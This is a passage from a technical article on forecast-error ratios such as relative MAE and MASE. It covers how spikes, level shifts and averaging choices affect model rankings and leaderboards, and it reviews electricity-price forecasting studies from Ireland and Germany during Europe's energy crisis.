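| 36 months before | 0.00 | +0.07 | +0.01 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 18 months before | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.33 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| 6 months before | +1.14 | +0.15 | +1.39 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
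| 1 month before | +1.62 | +1.44 | +1.90 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 6 months after the forecasts start | +1.14 | +1.28 | +1.33 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The Seasonal Naive results follow from its lag, because the method repeats the last 12 months. If the shift came 18 months or more before the forecasts, those 12 months were all at the new level and the shift did not make the forecasts worse. If it came six months before, half of those months were at the old level. The 18-month forecast used that half twice, so 12 of its 18 months were wrong. With a shift one month before, 17 months were wrong, and the increase in MASE was almost exactly 17/12 times as large.

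Old shifts made AutoETS's forecasts slightly worse, because it fits the whole history, but a shift six months back hurt them far less than it hurt the other models' forecasts. NHITS was strongly affected by shifts well inside its 18-month window and almost unaffected by those outside it. The figure of +0.33 for a shift at the edge of the window is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.23.

A method's ratio can fall even when its error rises. In the row for six months before, the shift raised AutoETS's error by 19%, but its ratio to Seasonal Naive fell from 0.80 to 0.44 because the benchmark's error more than doubled. When the shift came during the forecast period, the ratio rose to 0.97. No method could have predicted that shift, and all three missed it by similar amounts. Ebrahim and colleagues avoided this in their simulation by putting the jump 70% of the way through the history, which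 tests whether a method forecasts from the new level or returns to the old one.

Like *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Sprangers and colleagues scored both versions with the divisor from the undisturbed series, since a divisor from the disturbed series would have hidden part of the increase in error. With 126 months of history and a lag of 12, the divisor averages 114 changes, and a shift at least 12 months before the end affects 12 of them. If the average year-on-year change is normally one standard deviation, the shift would raise those 12 changes to about three standard deviations each and the divisor by 21%. AutoETS's MASE would then have fallen from 0.81 to about 0.72 after a shift 36 months before the end, even though its errors had grown.

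Sprangers and colleagues work for Nixtla, which develops the library, but their results are what one would expect from how the three methods use past data. The effect of a three-standard-deviation shift in simulated monthly data is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in electricity prices. Electricity forecasters also make new forecasts every day, so their benchmarks recover after one lag, whereas Seasonal Naive could not recover in this experiment.

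### Reducing the effect of spikes

Several methods make the ratio less sensitive to spikes. The table applies them to the original 100 hours, in which the model's ratio was 0.80 before the 1,000-euro spike.

| Method | Ratio with the spike |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rMAE | 0.60 |
| Median error of each forecast | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean of each forecast's errors | 0.77 |
| Errors capped at 50 euros | 0.78 |
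| Spike hour left out | 0.40 |
| Spike hour and its repeat left out | 0.80 |
| Spike left out of the divisor only | 1.79 |

The median removes the effect completely because it doesn't depend on the size of the larger errors. It would still be 8 euros if the model had missed 49 of the 100 hours by 1,000 euros. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* also lists a median version of MASE, but that version takes the median of the test errors only. The divisor is still an average, so spikes in the training period distort it. If the 100 hours with the spike were the training period for a calm test period, the divisor would be 29.8 euros and a median error of 8 euros would give a ratio of 0.27.

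A geometric mean multiplies the n errors together and takes the nth root. Every error counts, but large ones count much less than in an ordinary average. A single perfect forecast makes the result zero, however bad the others are, so the ratio is undefined if the naive forecast is exactly right in even one hour.

Capping replaces every error above a limit with the limit. Armstrong and Collopy suggested this for relative errors. However, someone has to choose the limit, and one that suits one price level may not suit another. With a cap of 50 euros, a model that is always off by 60 euros and a naive forecast that is always off by 100 would both have a capped error of 50 euros, giving a ratio of 1.

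To leave out the spike, the forecaster has to remove both the hour of the spike and the hour in which the naive forecast repeats it. Removing only the first eliminates the model's large error but leaves the naive forecast's second one, so the ratio falls to 0.40. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* mentions the option of excluding outliers only when calculating the divisor. In this example, that restores the divisor to its calm-period value of 10 euros, and the ratio becomes 1.79, the same as the MASE. Anyone who removes hours also has to decide which prices count as spikes, ideally before seeing how the models performed.

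Another option is a naive forecast that doesn't repeat isolated spikes, such as the median of the prices at the same hour one, two and three weeks earlier. A single spike never becomes the median of three prices, so this forecast would have a large error only once, when the spike occurs. The ratio would be 0.90 if its ordinary error were also 10 euros. But after a permanent jump it would need two weeks to recover instead of one, which would make models that adapt slowly look better.

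Finally, the divisor can come from a longer window, in which one spike or jump has less influence. Based on the settings of Ebrahim and colleagues' simulation, their jump of ten noise standard deviations should raise the MASE's divisor by about 34% with 24 observations of history but only 4% with 200. But a long window adapts slowly, so in a volatile month after a calm year, the ratio has the same problem as a MASE with a calm training period.

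## Averaging ratios over calm and volatile periods and over many series

A test period of a year or two usually contains both calm and volatile months, and the rMAE combines them into one number. The volatile months influence it more because their naive errors are larger.

### How a long test period weights its parts

Split the test period into parts. For each part, write n for the number of hours, N for the naive error and r for the rMAE. The model's MAE in that part is r × N, so its absolute errors there add up to n × N × r, while the naive forecast's add up to n × N. Adding up all the parts and dividing gives:

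rMAE of the whole period = sum of (n × N × r) / sum of (n × N)

This is an average of the parts' ratios, weighted by each part's share of the total naive error. The table applies it to a calm year and a crisis year of equal length.

| | Naive error | Model's MAE | rMAE | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm year | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 14% |
| Crisis year | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 86% |
| Both years | 35 | 19 | 0.54 | 100% |

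The plain average of the two ratios is 0.65. The pooled ratio is lower because six sevenths of the naive error comes from the crisis year. On the pooled measure, the model's total error in euros is 46% lower than the naive forecast's, which is the relevant figure for a trader with the same volume in every hour. Someone interested in a typical year may prefer 0.65.

But the plain average depends on how the analyst divides the period. Suppose the naive error is 4 in one half of the calm year and 16 in the other, while the model's error is 5 and 11 in the same halves. The ratios are then 1.25 and 0.69. If both halves of the crisis year have a ratio of 0.50, the average over the four half-years is 0.73, compared with 0.65 over the two full years. The pooled ratio is 0.54 in both cases.

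Pooling can also make an improved model look worse. Suppose the forecaster refines the model, lowering its ratio in calm conditions from 0.80 to 0.75, and the next test period is calm throughout. The new score of 0.75 looks much worse than the old pooled score of 0.54, even though the model has improved in the only conditions that both periods share.

The same reversal can happen when the model improves in both conditions, an example of Simpson's paradox. The ratio might fall from 0.80 to 0.75 in calm hours and from 0.50 to 0.48 in crisis hours, while only a tenth of the new period's hours are crisis hours. Those hours then account for 40% of the naive error, and the pooled ratio rises from 0.54 to 0.64. With the old weights of 14% for calm hours and 86% for crisis hours, the new ratios would average 0.52, which correctly shows an improvement on 0.54. This correction requires a ratio for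 each condition, so it can't be applied to a wholly calm period. For such a period, the only fair comparison is between 0.75 and the old calm-year ratio of 0.80.

Two models scored on the same prices share the same weights, so a model with the lower ratio in every part also has the lower pooled ratio. If each model is better in one part, the ranking usually depends on the volatile part. A rival with ratios of 0.60 in the calm year and 0.55 in the crisis year would have a pooled ratio of 0.56 and rank behind the original model, which has 0.54. But the rival's error was 25% smaller in the calm year and only 10% larger in the crisis, so it is the better choice for anyone who expects calm prices.

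### Ratios of single errors

The weighting also protects the rMAE from hours in which the naive forecast is almost exactly right, because the very large ratios for those hours get very small weights. Older measures lack this protection because they calculate a ratio for each forecast and then average the ratios with equal weight.

| Hour | Model's error | Naive error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |
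| 2 | 4 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.01 | 400 |

The rMAE for these four hours is 0.70, but the ratios average 100. A longer test period doesn't solve the problem. If both forecasts have normally distributed errors, the ratio's expected value is generally infinite, so the average doesn't converge.

Armstrong and Collopy used ratios of this kind in 1992 and knew that the ratios could become extremely large. One remedy they discussed is trimming, which discards the highest and lowest ratios. The median is the most extreme form of trimming. They also replaced ratios below 0.01 with 0.01 and those above 10 with 10 before taking the median or the geometric mean.

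| Average of the four ratios | Without limits | With limits of 0.01 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 100 | 2.9 |
| Geometric mean | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Median | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Even with the limits, both means are above 1 because of one hour, although the model was more accurate in the other three.

With many series, these measures worked better than the example suggests. Armstrong and Collopy took 90 yearly and 101 quarterly series from the M-competition, divided them into small samples and ranked up to 13 forecasting methods on each sample. A reliable measure should rank the methods similarly on every sample. The average correlation between rankings was 0.58 for the median ratio, 0.53 for the geometric mean, 0.50 for the MAPE and 0.20 for the RMSE. Armstrong and Collopy recommended the geometric mean for tuning a model and the median for choosing between methods when only a few series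 are available.

Another weakness of the geometric mean of single errors is that it depends mostly on accuracy in ordinary hours and gives little weight to occasional very large errors, which matters for prices with spikes. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, compare a method that makes many small errors and a few very large ones with a method whose errors follow a normal distribution. In one version of their example, the first method's RMSE is 10% larger, but its geometric mean error is 24% smaller. Its MAE would be 13% smaller.

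### Arithmetic or geometric mean?

A forecaster with many series can first average the errors within each series, which leaves one ratio per series, and then average those ratios. Davydenko and Fildes show that an overall MASE does this with an arithmetic mean. If n is the number of forecasts for a series and r is the model's MAE divided by the training-period naive error:

MASE = sum of (n × r) / sum of n

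They propose a geometric mean instead, and a ratio r that compares two forecasts over the same test period:

Average relative MAE = exp[sum of (n × ln r) / sum of n]

If a model's error ratios are 0.5 and 2 on two series with equally many forecasts, their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so the model seems worse than the naive forecast. The geometric mean is the square root of 0.5 × 2, which is 1. Davydenko and Fildes argue that halving the error in one series should offset doubling it in the other. In the arithmetic mean, halving lowers a ratio by 0.5 but doubling raises it by 1, which they regard as a bias in favor of the benchmark. Dividing the naive errors by the model's errors gives ratios of 2 and 0.5, which also average 1.25, so each forecast appears 25% worse than the other.

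They also object that series with small divisors dominate the MASE, even when a divisor is small only because a short training period happened to be quiet.

The objection about bias applies better to an average of rMAEs than to an average of MASE values, because a MASE of 1 doesn't mean that the model and the naive forecast were equally accurate. The objection about small divisors applies fully to MASE, even when an analyst uses it to compare two models.

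Davydenko and Fildes tested the measures on sales forecasts for 412 products from a European maker of household and personal care goods. Managers there had changed 69% of the statistical forecasts by hand. The changes lowered the MASE by 6%, from 0.96 to 0.90, and improved the average relative MAE by 10%. For upward changes alone, the MASE stayed at 0.97 while the average relative MAE improved by 4%. The trimmed MAPE differed much more from both measures, rising from 34.5% to 37.2%, as if the managers had made the forecasts worse.

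A good argument for the arithmetic mean is that costs add rather than multiply. The table shows three pairs of series, all measured in euros, with ratios of 0.5 and 2.

| Naive errors | Model's errors | Total naive error | Total model error | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 5 and 20 | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| 20 and 10 | 10 and 20 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 |
| 40 and 10 | 20 and 20 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |

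When the naive errors are equal, the arithmetic mean gives the correct ratio of the totals. The geometric mean is correct only in the middle row, where the naive error is twice as large in the series that the model forecasts well. When the series are in different units, such as euros and tonnes, their errors cannot be added, but the arithmetic mean still gives the total cost if an error the size of the naive error costs the same in every series. That is a strong assumption, but the geometric mean has no comparable interpretation as a cost.

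A model with ratios of 0.1 and 10 has a geometric mean of 1, the same as the naive benchmark. But if both naive errors are 10 euros, the model's errors are 1 and 100 euros, an average of 50.5 euros. The geometric mean can also favor risky models. Suppose a cautious model has a ratio of 0.8 on every series, while a risky one has 0.2 on half of them and 2.0 on the rest. The arithmetic means are 0.8 and 1.1, but the geometric means are 0.8 and 0.63.

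The geometric mean gives a ranking of models that doesn't depend on the benchmark, as the rMAE does within one test period. With an arithmetic mean over several periods or series, the ranking can change with the benchmark, as the table shows for two models and two naive forecasts.

| | Error in series 1 | Error in series 2 | Mean ratio to naive forecast X | Mean ratio to naive forecast Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
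| Model A | 2 | 8 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 4 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Naive forecast X | 4 | 10 | – | – |
| Naive forecast Y | 10 | 8 | – | – |

With the arithmetic mean, model A scores better when X is the naive benchmark and model B scores better when Y is, even though their forecasts are the same. With the geometric mean, A's score is 11% lower than B's in both cases, because the naive errors cancel. An analyst who uses the arithmetic mean should therefore check whether another reasonable naive forecast gives the same winner. The geometric mean's ranking doesn't need this check, but the model it ranks first may not be the cheapest to use.

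Papers still use both arithmetic and geometric means. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* uses the arithmetic mean of MASE on series from the M4 competition. Its network came second on the quarterly series by this measure but third by the competition's own score, which combines MASE with sMAPE. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) uses an arithmetic mean, weighted by dataset size, for series from older competitions and a geometric mean for GIFT-Eval, a newer benchmark.

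### When the mean and the median disagree

Using the median avoids having to choose between the two means, but the median can differ greatly from both. In *Likelihood-Based Ergodicity Transformations in Time Series Analysis*, Britto (2026) forecast 245 quarterly series on the US economy one quarter ahead, over 48 quarters up to September 2025. Britto prepared the data in three ways: with the standard transformations for this database; with the Box-Cox method, which finds a power of the data that steadies its variance; and with a new method that does the same for the changes from one quarter to the next.

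| | Standard | Box-Cox | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean MASE, all series | 1.14 | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| Median MASE, all series | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Mean MASE, employment | 1.82 | 2.00 | 1.73 |
| Median MASE, employment | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The database has 14 groups of series, such as prices, housing and employment. With the standard transformations, the mean was above 1 in eight of them. Britto writes that the median was below 1 in nearly all groups, but in the published table it is below 1 in every group, whichever transformation was used. In the employment group, the new method has the lower mean and the standard one has the lower median, so which method ranks better depends on the average used.

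Britto attributes the gap to a minority of series that are very volatile or hard to forecast. A few such series would be enough to produce it. If 45 of the 50 employment series had a MASE of 0.60, the other five would need to average about 13 to bring the mean to 1.82.

A few extreme quarters could have the same effect. The test period includes the spring of 2020, when US employment collapsed because of the pandemic. A single scaled error of 50 would add about 1 to the average of a series with 48 forecasts but would barely move its median. The distinction matters in practice because a forecaster can drop a series that is always hard to forecast but can't know in advance which quarters to avoid. Publishing the averages by quarter as well as by group would help to separate the two explanations.

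Britto also makes the common mistake of treating a MASE below 1 as proof of beating a random walk. If the medians include single quarters, even the naive forecast's own median would usually be below 1. The medians of about 0.6 are low enough to suggest skill in ordinary quarters, but they barely reflect how large the worst errors were.

### How current leaderboards combine the ratios

Developers of pre-trained forecasting models, which can forecast new series without further fitting, compare them on public leaderboards. *t0* (2026), which presents one such model, describes GIFT-Eval as the standard benchmark. For *GIFT-Eval* (2024), Aksu, Woo and colleagues assembled 144,000 series from seven fields and defined 97 test configurations, each a combination of dataset, time step and forecast length.

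*GIFT-Eval* first scored point forecasts with a percentage error and whole probability distributions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which equals the absolute error if the forecast is a single number. It divided each score by the seasonal naive forecast's score. It also averaged each model's rank over the 97 configurations to keep any one dataset from skewing the result. The change history on its Hugging Face page lists a later switch to MASE and the geometric mean.

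The current calculation has three steps:

1. For each configuration, calculate the model's MASE, with the seasonal naive forecast's training error as the divisor.
2. Divide it by the seasonal naive forecast's own MASE in the same configuration.
3. Take the geometric mean of the 97 results.

The division in step 2 changes what the score means. If a configuration has only one series, the training error cancels and the result is exactly the rMAE.

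With several series, a configuration's score is a weighted average of their rMAEs, by the same algebra as for calm and volatile periods. If each series has the same number of forecasts, the weights are proportional to the naive forecast's MASE on each series. For example, if two series have rMAEs of 0.8 and 0.5, and the naive forecast's MASE is 1 and 6, respectively, the score is 0.54. A series that became much more volatile after the training period therefore dominates its configuration's score. The geometric mean then prevents that configuration from dominating the other 96.

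On this leaderboard, a "MASE" below 1 means that the model was, on geometric average, more accurate than the seasonal naive forecast in the test period. The t0 model's score of 0.724 corresponds to an error 28% lower than the naive forecast's. *This Time is Different* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of monitoring data from computer systems, uses the same double division. Neither leaderboard's figures are comparable with a MASE calculated in the ordinary way.

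Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) follow a similar procedure in *fev-bench* for 100 forecasting tasks, some of which use Lago and colleagues' electricity price data. They average MASE arithmetically within each task, divide by the seasonal naive forecast's result and limit the ratio to between 0.01 and 100. Their skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean of these ratios. The limits resemble Armstrong and Collopy's, but they apply to a whole task's average error, so they should matter much less often.

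They use the geometric mean because it resists outliers, ratios of 0.5 and 2 cancel out, and the ranking doesn't depend on the benchmark as long as no ratio reaches a limit. However, a model that crashes or runs out of time on a task receives the seasonal naive forecast's error, so a model that would have had a ratio of 1.5 scores better by failing.

Shchur and colleagues also report a win rate, the share of comparisons with other models in which a model has the lower error. It does not reflect the size of the difference, and it changes when new models join the leaderboard. To see whether one model's lead over another is reliable, they compare the two again on 100 tasks drawn at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, and do this 1,000 times. If the lead disappears in many of the draws, it depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. This check is useful for small differences like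 the one in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), where a general model for data tables ranked sixth among 29 methods on fev-bench, 1.1 points ahead of a version specialized in time series.

Leaderboards may calculate skill scores against different benchmarks. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a test of forecasts that account for interventions, also uses a geometric mean and a win rate, but its benchmark repeats the last observed value and ignores the season. In Aksu and colleagues' results, this plain naive forecast had a CRPS 2.29 times that of the seasonal naive forecast for transport data and 0.94 times for sales data. A model could therefore look far more skilful on transport data against the plain benchmark than against the seasonal one.

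An overall score also doesn't show where each model does well. In Aksu and colleagues' first results, PatchTST, a neural network trained separately on each dataset, had an average rank of 4.0 on web and cloud data and 8.6 on healthcare data. The largest version of Chronos, a pre-trained model, had an average rank of 11.7 on web and cloud data and 4.2 on healthcare data. By these ranks, PatchTST was the better of the two for a cloud provider and Chronos was better for a hospital.

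*Beyond Static Leaderboards*, the October 2026 benchmark with altered series, reports separate results for eight features, including trends, switches between price levels and links to other series. It measures accuracy on series where a feature has been strengthened, and how closely the change in a model's forecast matches the change in the true values. Google's TimesFM 3.0 was the most accurate model on at least five of the eight features in every set of tests, but it responded relatively weakly to stronger trends. A straight line fitted to the data responded best to them. Another model, Toto 2.0, fell from an average rank of about second on short forecasts to about fifth on long ones.

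The paper also tests whether these details help in choosing a model. Three models are picked using some of the datasets, and the choice succeeds if they include the best model for the hidden datasets. Choosing by overall MASE succeeded in 65.4% of 211 cases. Choosing by accuracy on the relevant feature raised the success rate to 66.4%, and choosing by response raised it to 68.7%. The larger gain is seven cases, which could be chance. For series that switch between levels, the feature most like a jump in prices, both of these methods succeeded in 25 of 37 cases, and overall MASE succeeded in 24.

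## What the ratios showed in the energy crisis and in calmer times

During Europe's energy crisis, forecasting models had to predict prices far above those in their training data. Ghelasi and Ziel (2024), in *From day-ahead to mid and long-term horizons with econometric electricity price forecasting*, put the average German day-ahead price at about 40 euros until late 2021. Prices then climbed above 800 euros in 2022 and averaged slightly below 100 from 2023. In all the studies below, the models' errors in euros rose sharply during the crisis, but the rMAE followed no common pattern. It rose in Ireland as prices climbed, while in Germany it was lower in 2022 than in the two calmer years that followed.

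### Ireland from 2020 to 2022

Harkin and Liu tested 11 models on Irish prices in each of the 11 quarters from January 2020 to September 2022. They fitted each model separately on the six months before the quarter, the year before it and a longer history of up to two years, giving 33 candidates per quarter. Their naive forecast repeated the previous day's price at the same hour. The table shows the candidate with the lowest MAE in each quarter, and the naive error is its MAE divided by its rMAE. The "single neuron" is the simplest possible neural network, which amounts to a linear regression.

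| Quarter | Best model | Training period | MAE | Naive error | rMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 Q1 | Boosted trees | 14 months | 7.50 | 12.3 | 0.61 |
| 2020 Q2 | Boosted trees | 6 months | 5.33 | 8.7 | 0.61 |
| 2020 Q3 | Boosted trees | 20 months | 5.69 | 10.5 | 0.54 |
| 2020 Q4 | Random forest | 2 years | 10.76 | 17.6 | 0.61 |
| 2021 Q1 | Boosted trees | 2 years | 11.96 | 18.4 | 0.65 |
| 2021 Q2 | Single neuron | 2 years | 12.80 | 19.4 | 0.66 |
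| 2021 Q3 | Linear regression | 1 year | 17.76 | 23.7 | 0.75 |
| 2021 Q4 | Single neuron | 1 year | 28.28 | 43.5 | 0.65 |
| 2022 Q1 | Single neuron | 1 year | 35.13 | 56.7 | 0.62 |
| 2022 Q2 | Boosted trees | 1 year | 37.72 | 39.7 | 0.95 |
| 2022 Q3 | Single neuron | 6 months | 37.15 | 47.0 | 0.79 |

Harkin and Liu note that the MAE rose almost fivefold while the rMAE rose much less. They conclude that the models lost accuracy, but not as much as the MAE suggests.

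The naive errors support this reading. From the first quarter to the last, the models' MAE grew by a factor of 5.0 and the naive error by a factor of 3.8. Most of the increase therefore came from the market becoming harder to forecast. Relative to the naive error, the models' MAE grew by a factor of only 1.3.

Harkin and Liu also say that all their metrics rose consistently, but the rMAE did not. It fell from 0.75 to 0.62 between the third quarter of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022, while the MAE doubled. The rMAE was almost the same in the first quarters of 2020, 2021 and 2022 (0.61, 0.65 and 0.62), which share a season, although the MAE was more than four times as high in early 2022 as in early 2020.

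The rMAE rose from 0.62 to 0.95 in spring 2022, mostly because its divisor, the naive error, fell by 30%. This fall alone would have raised the rMAE to 0.88. The best model's error rose by only 7%.

The figure of 0.95 is still a poor result for the models. Yesterday's price had become a much better forecast, and the best of 33 candidates barely improved on it. One possible reason is that the winter quarter had more short spikes, which would have inflated its naive error because the naive forecast misses each isolated spike twice. Consistent with this, the RMSE of the winning models fell from 54.8 to 47.9 euros between the two quarters even though the MAE rose, so very large errors contributed less in spring.

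The next table combines the quarters into years and adds the average price. The figures for 2022 cover nine months.

| Year | Average price | MAE | Naive error | MAE / average price | rMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 37.6 | 7.3 | 12.3 | 19% | 0.59 |
| 2021 | 136.1 | 17.7 | 26.2 | 13% | 0.67 |
| 2022 | 239.8 | 36.7 | 47.8 | 15% | 0.77 |

The forecast error was smaller as a share of the price in 2022 than in 2020, but the rMAE was worse. This happened because the average price rose by a factor of 6.4 and the naive error by a factor of only 3.9. Expensive gas raised the whole price level more than it raised the differences between one day and the next.

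### Picking the winner afterwards

Harkin and Liu chose the best model of each quarter by its error in that same quarter, which no forecaster could have done in advance. How much this overstates the accuracy a forecaster could have achieved depends on how much the models' errors differ. In the third quarter of 2021, the best model was a linear regression fitted on one year of data. A forecaster who kept using it in the next quarter would have had an rMAE of 0.66, compared with 0.65 for that quarter's best model.

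A year later, the same habit of trusting the previous quarter's winner would have done no better than repeating yesterday's price. In the third quarter of 2022, the candidates' rMAE ranged from 0.79 to 3.39, and only three of them clearly beat yesterday's price. The previous quarter's winner, boosted trees fitted on one year of data, did not make the top five, so its rMAE was at least 1.01.

Two other choices favour the models. Harkin and Liu selected the input variables and tuned the settings by testing them on January to September 2022, the same months covered by the last three rows of the quarterly table. The gains were modest, about 1% from the choice of variables and up to 6% from the settings. The inputs also include the gas price on the day of delivery and the wind power on the grid during the hour being forecast, neither of which is known when the auction closes the day before.

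Both choices make the reported ratios too low. The tuning helped most in 2022, when the ratios were highest, so a realistic test would probably have shown a steeper rise than the reported one from 0.59 to 0.77.

### Germany from 2022 to 2024

*Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting* (Ben Amor and Ziel, 2025) tested 12 models on German prices from 15 January 2022 to 13 January 2025. The most accurate model combines a linear regression, a linear component that tracks gradual changes, and a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier days. Ben Amor and Ziel trained the three parts together and updated them every day. The naive forecast was the price from a week earlier.

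The table shows this model's results for each test year, which starts in mid-January. Ben Amor and Ziel also report the naive forecast's RMSE in euros and as a share of the average price, and dividing the first by the second gives the average price.

| Test year | Average price | MAE | Naive error | MAE / average price | rMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 233 | 27.1 | 85.7 | 12% | 0.317 |
| 2023 | 95 | 13.0 | 33.2 | 14% | 0.391 |
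| 2024 | 79 | 12.8 | 32.8 | 16% | 0.389 |

The model's MAE in euros was twice as large in 2022 as in either later year, but its rMAE was lowest in 2022. From 2022 to 2023 the MAE fell by 52% and the naive error fell by 61%, so the rMAE rose by 23%. Each of the other 11 models also had its highest MAE and lowest rMAE in 2022.

Ben Amor and Ziel write that all models performed worse in 2022 and attribute the low ratios to larger divisors. Their arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the models had more skill that year. The rMAE divides by the naive forecast's error to adjust for difficulty. If last week's price was a fair benchmark in all three years, the models did better in 2022 relative to how hard each year was to forecast.

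Over all three years, the best model had an MAE of 17.6 euros and an rMAE of 0.349. The crisis year accounts for 56% of the total naive error, so it has more weight in that rMAE than the other two years combined. The plain average of the three yearly ratios is 0.366.

The years 2023 and 2024 look equally difficult to forecast by the rMAE, but 2024 looks harder by squared errors. The best model's RMSE was 32% of the naive forecast's in 2022, 41% in 2023 and 47% in 2024. Its RMSE rose from 19.4 euros in 2023 to 26.2 euros in 2024, although its MAE fell slightly. A small number of very large errors must have caused this, and they have little effect on the rMAE.

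### A second German model and its trading profits

Results from a different kind of model support the German pattern. Serafin and Nitka (2025), in *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, fitted a regression on the past days that most resembled the day to be forecast in prices, fuel costs and expected demand. They averaged the forecasts from several versions that used different numbers of similar days. They report the RMSE for each calendar year but no naive forecast. Ben Amor and Ziel's naive RMSE can serve as the divisor because it covers almost the same days.

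Serafin and Nitka also simulated a battery that buys power in one hour of the day and sells it in another. It loses 10% of the energy when charging and another 10% when discharging, and it trades only if the forecast profit is at least 50 euros. They compared its profit with that of a trader who knows all prices in advance.

| Germany | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's RMSE | 23.3 | 41.9 | 22.6 | 34.0 |
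| Naive RMSE | – | 113.8 | 47.5 | 55.5 |
| Ratio | – | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Battery's profit | 5,125 | 24,439 | 7,801 | 20,553 |
| Profit with perfect foresight | 7,756 | 29,759 | 10,932 | 25,659 |
| Share of possible profit | 66% | 82% | 71% | 80% |

The ratio of the RMSEs was again lowest in 2022. The battery also earned its largest share of the possible profit that year, so the forecasts were at their best in the crisis by two very different measures. In 2024, the ratio was at its worst, but the share of profit was the second highest. Scheduling the battery only requires knowing which hours will be cheap and which expensive, so a forecast can be far too low for an expensive hour and still be good enough to identify it.

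The share of possible profit varies with market conditions too. In Spain and New England, where Serafin and Nitka ran the same test, the battery also earned a larger share in 2022 than in 2021 or 2023. Large price differences between hours may simply be easier to exploit, just as it may be easier to forecast more accurately than last week's price does when prices swing widely.

### Comparison with cheaper years

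Ben Amor and Ziel's test starts in 2022, so it compares the crisis with its aftermath and not with the years before. Lago and colleagues provide an earlier German benchmark, tested on 2016 and 2017 with the same weekly naive forecast. *Erratum to "Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices"* (Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues, 2021) corrected the German results for the regression model LEAR. In the corrected tables, the average of four neural networks has an MAE of 3.41 euros and an rMAE of 0.374.

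The best model of 2022–2024 therefore had an error five times as large in euros as the earlier best model, but a ratio 7% lower. This doesn't show that forecasting improved, because the newer model is a different type of model and uses the prices of gas, coal, oil and carbon permits. Ben Amor and Ziel also ran LEAR and the neural network from Lago and colleagues' library without fuel and carbon prices, as in the original study, which allows a closer comparison. The ranges in the first column cover the four versions of each model in the corrected tables.

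| | 2016–2017 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive error | 9.1 | 85.7 | 33.2 | 32.8 |
| rMAE of the neural network | 0.394–0.422 | 0.355 | 0.462 | 0.464 |
| rMAE of LEAR | 0.431–0.469 | 0.436 | 0.551 | 0.520 |

The naive error was more than nine times as large in 2022 as in 2016–2017, yet LEAR's rMAE was within its old range and the network's was below it. Judged by MAE alone, both models would seem to have failed in the crisis, but by rMAE the disappointing years were 2023 and 2024, when prices had calmed down.

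One explanation is that the models were then learning from crisis data that no longer described the market. Another is that the 2022 ratios made the models look better than they were, because last week's price is a poor forecast while prices climb and fall steeply. The results in the table are consistent with both explanations.

The markets compared also differ, since Germany shared a price zone with Austria until October 2018. A model's set-up also affects its error. El Mahtout and Ziel ran the library's neural network on nearly the same days of 2023 as Ben Amor and Ziel, also with fuel prices, but cut its training period from two years to one. They got an MAE of 17.7 euros instead of 13.8. This 29% gap is larger than most of the differences between years in the table.

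That test was part of a comparison of German forecasts before, during and after the crisis. El Mahtout and Ziel date the crisis from September 2021 to mid-January 2023. The period before it starts in January 2021, and the period after it runs to January 2024.

| | Before | Crisis | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE of El Mahtout and Ziel's best model | 5.94 | 24.31 | 11.51 |
| MAE of LEAR | 7.88 | 32.54 | 17.01 |
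| MAE of the library's neural network | 6.56 | 29.76 | 17.73 |
| Best model / LEAR | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Best model / neural network | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The paper reports no naive errors for these periods, so its ratios show which model performed better, but not whether all the models became less accurate relative to the naive forecast. The new model was the best. Its error quadrupled in the crisis, but so did LEAR's, which left its lead over LEAR at 25%. Its lead over the neural network grew from 9% to 18% and then to 35%.

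Ben Amor and Ziel provide the missing naive error for the last period, after the crisis. Their figure of 33.2 euros for 2023 covers the same days except for a shift of one day. Dividing by it gives ratios of 0.35 for El Mahtout and Ziel's best model, 0.51 for LEAR and 0.53 for the neural network.

### Why did the ratio rise in Ireland but not in Germany?

The Irish and German results contradict each other less than they seem to, because the two tests overlap only from January to September 2022. The Irish ratios are higher in the crisis than in the low-price years before it, and the German ratios are higher in the aftermath than in the crisis. Still, the earlier German figures suggest that the ratio there didn't rise going into the crisis, and this difference from the Irish result needs explaining.

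Fuel prices can't be the main reason for the German pattern. Gas drove the price of electricity in both countries, and in Ireland the correlation between the two rose from 0.33 in 2019 to 0.78 in 2021. But models in both studies had the gas price as an input, and the Irish ones even had it for the day of delivery. In Germany, including fuel prices reduced LEAR's MAE by 7% in 2022 and the neural network's by 2%, but both models still had their lowest ratio that year without them.

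The lag of the naive forecast is a better explanation. Harkin and Liu compared their models with yesterday's price, which follows a climbing market closely, while the German studies used last week's price, which trails behind it. Ben Amor and Ziel's best model would have had the same ratio in 2022 as in 2023 if the naive error in 2022 had been 69 euros instead of 86. For the lag to explain the different results, the error in 2022 would therefore have to be 19% smaller with yesterday's price than with last week's, but not in 2023. That is plausible because prices rose and fell steeply in 2022.

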